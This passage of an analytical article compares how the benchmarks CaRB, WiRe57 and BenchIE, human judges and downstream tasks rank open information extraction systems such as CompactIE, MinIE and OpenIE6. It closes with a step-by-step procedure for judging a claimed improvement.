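A model that passes either test preserves what the human judges have in common, including any bias they share. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is too little shared judgement to preserve. They also warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a minority of the judges. In a comparison of systems, the model's mistakes could favour one system's style even if their overall number is acceptable. Researchers can check this by having people label a random sample from each system and comparing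 the model's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections for each one.

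## Deciding what to believe when the measures disagree

When measures count different things, reliable judges and a large sample aren't enough to settle which of two systems is better. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues scored CompactIE and five other extractors on three benchmarks and had people check the extractors' output. Their figures show how far measures can diverge for the same systems.

### Six extractors and five rankings

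The last three columns of the table come from the two students' blinded check of 100 sentences.

| System | CaRB F1 | WiRe57 F1 | BenchIE F1 | Human precision | Correct | Correct and compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NestIE | 40.6 | 21.0 | 16.0 | 49.1% | 84 | 83 |
| MinIE | 41.6 | 31.0 | 33.7 | 58.0% | 217 | 171 |
| IMoJIE | 46.5 | 27.0 | 18.6 | 90.0% | 156 | 83 |
| OpenIE6 | 44.4 | 22.8 | 25.3 | 78.0% | 210 | 137 |
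| Multi2OIE | 46.3 | 24.1 | 22.8 | 78.6% | 151 | 90 |
| CompactIE | 45.0 | 31.8 | 26.2 | 75.8% | 175 | 166 |

NestIE is last or joint last in every column, but the rankings otherwise have little in common. IMoJIE leads on CaRB and has the highest human precision, yet comes fifth on BenchIE. MinIE leads on BenchIE, although the students rejected 42% of its triples.

Whether human evaluation agrees with CaRB's word-counting or with BenchIE depends on what people count. Ranking the systems by human-judged precision gives CaRB's order, except that the neighbours CompactIE and OpenIE6 are swapped. Ranking them by the number of correct and compact triples gives BenchIE's order, apart from the tie for last place.

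CaRB's F1 scores agree with human judgments of precision partly by luck, because CaRB's precision scores don't agree with them. NestIE has the highest CaRB precision of the six systems, 53.4, but the students gave it the lowest precision. Its CaRB F1 is low because of its recall, which the students didn't measure.

### Why IMoJIE and MinIE change places

Lamarche and Langlais show the output of seven extractors for a sentence about John Crozier, an aviation pioneer who began building a flying machine and was killed in a feud before he could finish it. IMoJIE puts nearly all of this into one triple with a 23-word object. The triple is true, so a judge who asks only whether the sentence asserts it should accept it. BenchIE's rule would reject it because it matches no entry in any reasonable list of single facts.

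MinIE writes nine short triples for the same sentence. Several are useful, including one stating that the pioneer was killed in Grainger County, but (he; complete; it) is false because he died before completing it. Extracting facts this way helps MinIE on a measure that counts how many separate facts a system finds, and hurts it on a measure of how often its triples are correct.

BenchIE's strictness also affects some systems more than others. The number of triples that matched no listed fact can be calculated from its published precision and recall. The table gives that number per 100 sentences, next to the number the students rejected.

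| System | Rejected by students | Unmatched on BenchIE |
|---|---|---|
| NestIE | 87 | 78 |
| MinIE | 157 | 166 |
| IMoJIE | 17 | 110 |
| OpenIE6 | 59 | 213 |
| Multi2OIE | 41 | 112 |
| CompactIE | 56 | 127 |

The two columns cover different samples of CaRB's sentences, so small differences between them are not meaningful. For the two rule-based systems, NestIE and MinIE, BenchIE rejects about as many triples as people do. For the four neural systems, it rejects between two and six times as many as people do. So more than half of the neural triples that BenchIE rejects are probably true statements.

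Some of them are true statements in a wording that BenchIE's annotators forgot, which is a fault in the benchmark. Others merge several facts, and rejecting those is a policy that a database builder may well want. Lamarche and Langlais provide some evidence that the policy matters more. The systems' scores under exact matching correlated at 0.96 with the scores from the manual matching, which rejects triples that merge three or more facts, while WiRe57's word-counting rule managed only 0.22. (The comparison used BenchIE-FL's gold set, so the 0.96 doesn't show how complete BenchIE's lists are.)

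People who judge whether a triple is true favour IMoJIE, while those who judge whether it is a separate, usable fact favour MinIE or CompactIE. There is therefore no single human judgement to compare a benchmark against.

### Checking the claims made for CompactIE

According to the CompactIE paper's abstract, the system finds 1.5 to 2 times as many compact triples as previous systems. In the students' counts, it found 2.0 times as many as IMoJIE and 1.8 times as many as Multi2OIE, but only 1.2 times as many as OpenIE6 and slightly fewer than MinIE. The paper's introduction limits the claim to systems of comparable precision, which excludes MinIE but not OpenIE6. The figure of 1.5 may come from comparing percentages instead of counts, since 94.9% of CompactIE's correct triples were compact, compared with 65.2% of OpenIE6's.

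The paper also overstates CompactIE's lead on WiRe57. It reports leads of 7.2 to 9 points over the neural systems and 5.8 to 10.8 over the rule-based ones, but its own table shows leads of 4.8 to 9.0 and 0.8 to 10.8, respectively. The 7.2 and 5.8 figures are leads over each group's average rather than its best system. A lead of 0.8 points over MinIE on 56 sentences is no evidence of a real difference.

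The same counts support a better argument for CompactIE. Of all the triples it produced, 72% were both correct and compact, compared with 46% to 51% for the other five systems. The gap is far too large to be chance, though the definition of compactness suits CompactIE's design.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also changed the test sets. Before scoring, they removed every gold triple that had a whole clause inside one of its slots, which was 16 of WiRe57's 325 triples and 614 of CaRB's 2,715 (23%). They disclose this and justify it as fairer, because neither benchmark was made for compact triples. But a system that correctly produces one of the removed triples may now lose precision for it, and CompactIE almost never produces one. On CaRB's sentences, its slots contain 0.07 clauses on average, compared with 0.39 to 0.56 for the other neural systems.

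The CaRB and WiRe57 columns therefore can't be compared with scores from other papers, and they probably overstate CompactIE's performance. Even with this advantage, CompactIE came third on CaRB. The BenchIE scores and the students' labels are better evidence because they don't depend on the removal.

Some of the paper's smaller comparisons are more reliable. CompactIE uses one model to find the pieces of the triples and another to link them. When a single model did both jobs, F1 fell from 45.0 to 35.8 on CaRB and from 31.8 to 17.6 on WiRe57. Both scorers count shared words and could miss the same errors, but the drop is large. The two versions also aim at the same kind of triple, which avoids most of the style differences that confuse the comparison with IMoJIE or MinIE.

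### A lower score is not a truer one

Gashteovski and colleagues report that systems scored higher on CaRB than on BenchIE, by an average of 14 points for precision, 38 for recall and 26 for F1. They conclude that CaRB greatly overestimates what extractors can do. Their averages include the naive baseline, and for the six real systems alone the gaps are 13, 33 and 25 points.

The size of the gap alone doesn't show that CaRB's scores are too high, because a scorer that rejected every output would produce an even larger gap. Showing that requires an estimate of the correct score. For precision, the students' labels provide one, and they suggest that CaRB's score is too low.

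| System | BenchIE precision | CaRB precision | Accepted by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinIE | 43% | 45% | 58% |
| OpenIE6 | 31% | 48% | 78% |
| Multi2OIE | 39% | 60% | 79% |

The CaRB figures here are from Gashteovski and colleagues, who scored the systems without removing the gold triples that contain clauses. If precision means the share of triples that are true, CaRB underestimates it for all three systems and BenchIE underestimates it more. BenchIE may be closer if precision means the share of triples that are separate facts in a usable form.

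For recall, the case against CaRB is much stronger, but it rests on the naive baseline's high score and not on the 33 points.

The F1 gap ranges from 9 points for Stanford's extractor to 38 for RnnOIE and Multi2OIE, so the choice of benchmark changes which system wins. If the gap were the same for every system, it wouldn't affect the choice between them.

### Do better scores mean better results in use?

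One way out of the argument is to put the triples to work and see which benchmark predicted the outcome. Lamarche and Langlais did this with three tasks:

- **Finding an answer in a passage.** Each extractor processed 100 short passages, each with a question. It earned a point if one of its triples matched an acceptable answer.
- **Complex questions.** A program called QUEST built a graph from the triples in web documents and used it to answer 50 questions. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct answer.
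- **Filling a knowledge base.** The extractors processed more than 7,000 sentences annotated with 15 kinds of relation, such as place of birth. A triple counted if its subject and object were exactly those of an annotated fact. The relation's wording didn't matter.

IMoJIE was too slow for the last two. Running it on QUEST's documents would have taken over two months.

| System | Passages | Complex questions | Knowledge base | Words per triple |
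|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinIE | 0.270 | 0.095 | 0.396 | 7.9 |
| ReVerb | 0.230 | 0.092 | 0.149 | 7.5 |
| ClausIE | 0.180 | 0.089 | 0.026 | 10.9 |
| OpenIE6 | 0.170 | 0.087 | 0.064 | 12.2 |
| Multi2OIE | 0.170 | 0.090 | 0.014 | 12.2 |
| IMoJIE | 0.170 | – | – | 13.4 |
| CompactIE | 0.160 | 0.093 | 0.006 | 9.3 |

The next table shows how well each benchmark's scores correlated with these results. The last row instead shows the correlation for brevity, calculated from the words per triple above, with shorter triples counted as better.

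| Measure | Passages | Complex questions | Knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRB | −0.65 | −0.58 | −0.38 |
| WiRe57 | 0.04 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| BenchIE | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| BenchIE-FL | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Short triples | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

Lamarche and Langlais conclude that their BenchIE-FL is the best guide to real performance. The pattern is consistent, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than a reader might draw from the figures of 0.94.

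With seven systems, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in magnitude to be statistically significant, and with six, about 0.81. None of the correlations for CaRB, WiRe57 or BenchIE is that strong. CaRB's −0.65 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.94 to 0.20, so it is evidence that CaRB is a poor predictor, but not that a high CaRB score indicates a worse system.

MinIE also has too much influence on the correlations. It accounts for 73% of the variation in the knowledge-base scores and 59% of the variation in the passage scores. Any measure that puts MinIE well ahead of the rest will correlate strongly with the scores on both tasks, however it orders the other systems. On the passages, the four neural extractors differ by a single answer in 100. Lamarche and Langlais publish the benchmark scores only as a chart, so nobody can exclude MinIE and recalculate the correlations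 exactly.

Brevity, measured by the number of words in a triple, predicted results on all three tasks better than BenchIE did, and results on the complex questions better than BenchIE-FL did. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a benchmark that rewards good triples from one that rewards short ones. Word count is still a poor measure of quality, since a program that output random one-word slots would score very well on it.

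Two of the tasks also share conventions with BenchIE-FL. For the passages, Lamarche and Langlais rewrote the answers in BenchIE's format and used BenchIE-FL's matching rule to decide whether a triple contained the answer. The 0.94 is therefore partly a result of using the same rule on both sides. They argue that rewriting the answers only corrected mistakes. That may be true, but the matching rule still isn't independent of BenchIE-FL.

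Scores on the knowledge-base task depend heavily on where a system puts prepositions. If the annotated fact links Anna Berg to Oslo, (Anna Berg; lives in; Oslo) counts and (Anna Berg; lives; in Oslo) doesn't. In the printed output for the Crozier sentence, ReVerb and MinIE, which both score above 0.1 on the task, put the preposition in the relation ("was killed in"). ClausIE, OpenIE6, Multi2OIE and CompactIE, which all score below 0.1, leave it in the object. MinIE, which is built on ClausIE and moves words from the object into the relation, among other changes, scores fifteen times as high as ClausIE.

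BenchIE-FL requires the same preposition placement, so the two were likely to agree. The difference matters to someone who loads triples into a database unchanged. Anyone else could move the preposition with a few lines of code, and that might change the ranking considerably.

The complex questions are therefore the most independent of the three tasks, but they can hardly distinguish the systems. Ranking one more correct answer first would add 0.020 to a system's score, which is more than the 0.008 gap between the worst and best systems.

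The study still supports the modest conclusion that two old rule-based extractors did better than four neural ones on the passages, the opposite of what CaRB would have led a developer to expect. CompactIE's developers wanted short triples that people could use to fill knowledge bases, but CompactIE came last on that task. Besides the problem with prepositions, it sometimes cuts a slot short. For Crozier it produced (an early aviation; could complete; it), with the word "pioneer" missing. Its triples are compact by the students' definition, but an exact comparison of names fails when the subject is missing a word.

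### Matching the measure to the use

To learn what users need from OpenIE, Pei and colleagues read papers that use it and noted which properties the researchers said they wanted.

| Use | Properties wanted |
|---|---|
| Question answering | High recall, extra arguments, inferred relations |
| Completing partial facts | High recall, high precision, extra arguments, inferred relations |
| Summarising | High recall, high precision, inferred relations |
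| Finding patterns of events | High recall, extra arguments, inferred relations |
| Filling a knowledge base | High recall, speed |

Extra arguments are details, such as a time or place, that have their own slot. An inferred relation uses a word that isn't in the sentence.

The table records what papers mentioned, not what experiments showed. It has no tick for precision under knowledge bases, though most people would want a knowledge base to have few false entries. The table is more useful as a list of questions. For example, every use needs high recall, which is the figure CaRB measures worst.

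They base their advice on retraining seven neural extractors on the same data. If an application needs extra arguments, the extractor or its training set should support them, and preferably both. If it needs inferred relations, both the extractor and the training set should support them. If speed matters, IMoJIE is a bad choice because it processes two sentences per second, compared with 29 for Multi2OIE and 69 for CIGL-OIE, the version of OpenIE6 without the conjunction analyser.

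The advice about speed is safe to follow. The evidence for the other advice is weaker than the reported significance tests imply, because for each question Pei and colleagues picked the test set and scoring rule that gave the largest difference. With several test sets and three rules to choose from, some large differences will occur by chance.

Pei and colleagues then tried three of the extractors in QUEST. Multi2OIE had the highest average F1 under CaRB's rule (0.55), ahead of CIGL-OIE (0.50) and OpenIE6 (0.44). CIGL-OIE had the highest average recall, followed by OpenIE6 and Multi2OIE. They expected recall to matter more, because QUEST works better with a larger graph.

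| Extractor in QUEST | Score (average of 1/rank) | Correct answer first | Correct answer in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEST's own rules | 0.132 | 8.0% | 16.7% |
| CIGL-OIE | 0.111 | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| OpenIE6 | 0.104 | 6.0% | 14.7% |
| Multi2OIE | 0.094 | 5.3% | 14.0% |

The order matches their prediction, and the system with the best F1 came last. But the percentages fit a set of 150 questions, which would mean nine correct first answers for CIGL-OIE and OpenIE6 and eight for Multi2OIE. In Lamarche and Langlais's run of QUEST, Multi2OIE beat OpenIE6, also by a tiny margin. The two studies used different training data, questions and scoring, so they don't contradict each other, but they give no reason to prefer either system for this task.

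All three neural extractors in the test did worse than the simple rules that QUEST's developers had written for the purpose, and they needed help to do even that well. Pei and colleagues replaced pronouns with names and, wherever a long object contained an entity that QUEST recognised, added a shorter triple with only that entity as its object. Adapting the output may matter more than the choice of extractor, and no benchmark score measures it.

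(Pei and colleagues tested only neural systems, left out BenchIE, and generalised from this one application, all of which they acknowledge.)

BenchIE's variants are another way to match a measure to a use. ClausIE did best on the variant that ignores slot boundaries. MinIE did best on the entity variant, where the scores of ClausIE and the neural systems dropped sharply. On the minimality variant, MinIE lost half its score but still led, and Stanford's extractor came second, although its F1 on the standard benchmark is joint last.

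### A procedure for judging a claimed gain

The steps below run roughly from cheap to expensive, so a claim that fails early needs no further work.

1. Write down the use and what it needs before looking at any scores. A database that nobody checks needs few false triples. A search index needs many distinct facts and can tolerate some errors.
2. Check that only the system changed. Both systems need the same sentences, gold answers and version of the scorer, and nobody should have filtered the test set to suit one of them. If the training data changed too, the gain may come from that.
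3. Ignore any figure on which a worthless output beats a real system. On CaRB this rules out recall and makes F1 doubtful.
4. Score the saved outputs again with a different kind of measure, not with another rule that counts shared words.
5. If the measures disagree, read about 50 outputs that one of them credits and the other doesn't. Sort them into false statements, merged facts, facts missing from the gold set, and facts divided differently between the slots. Then decide which of these would matter for the use in step 1.
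6. Have people judge a fresh random sample blind, using criteria based on that use. They should mark repeated facts, and the result needs a confidence interval for the difference between the systems.
7. Try both systems in the real task, after giving both the same simple clean-up. Check whether something trivial, such as the length of the output, would have predicted the winner.

Some combinations of results come up repeatedly.

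| Result | Likely reason | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|
| The gain appears only on the scorer used in development | The system fits the scorer | Keep the old system |
| The score for shared words falls, but the fact-level score and the number of correct outputs rise | The first scorer favours merged facts | Adopt it if the use needs separate facts |
| Judges accept more, but the fact-level score falls | True statements that merge facts or have unlisted wordings | Adopt it for text that people read; split the facts before filling a database |
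| More correct outputs at the same precision | New facts, or the same facts repeated or cut more finely | Count distinct facts first |
| All measures rise, but by less than the margin of error | Possibly chance | Judge more sentences, or choose by speed and cost |
| All measures rise, but the task goes no better | Wrong format, or a need that nobody measured | Fix the format and try again |

Suppose a developer uses OpenIE6 to fill a knowledge base and is considering switching to CompactIE. The developer needs true, short triples with clean names in the subject and object. CompactIE leads by 0.6 points on CaRB and 9.0 on WiRe57, but both test sets had lost gold triples of a kind that CompactIE doesn't produce, so these leads are doubtful under step 2. On BenchIE, which nobody altered, CompactIE leads by 0.9 points. That lead is too small to settle the choice, and it doesn't show that CompactIE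 found fewer facts (about 257 to OpenIE6's 289) but also produced fewer unmatched triples (380 to 640).

The students' labels favour CompactIE more clearly. Its precision is about the same as OpenIE6's, but 72% of its output is both correct and compact, compared with 51% of OpenIE6's. Switching without other changes would probably still make the database worse, because CompactIE scored only 0.006 in the knowledge-base task, while OpenIE6 scored 0.064. The developer should first move the prepositions out of both systems' objects, discard triples with cut-off names, and run both again on a few hundred sentences from the database's own sources.
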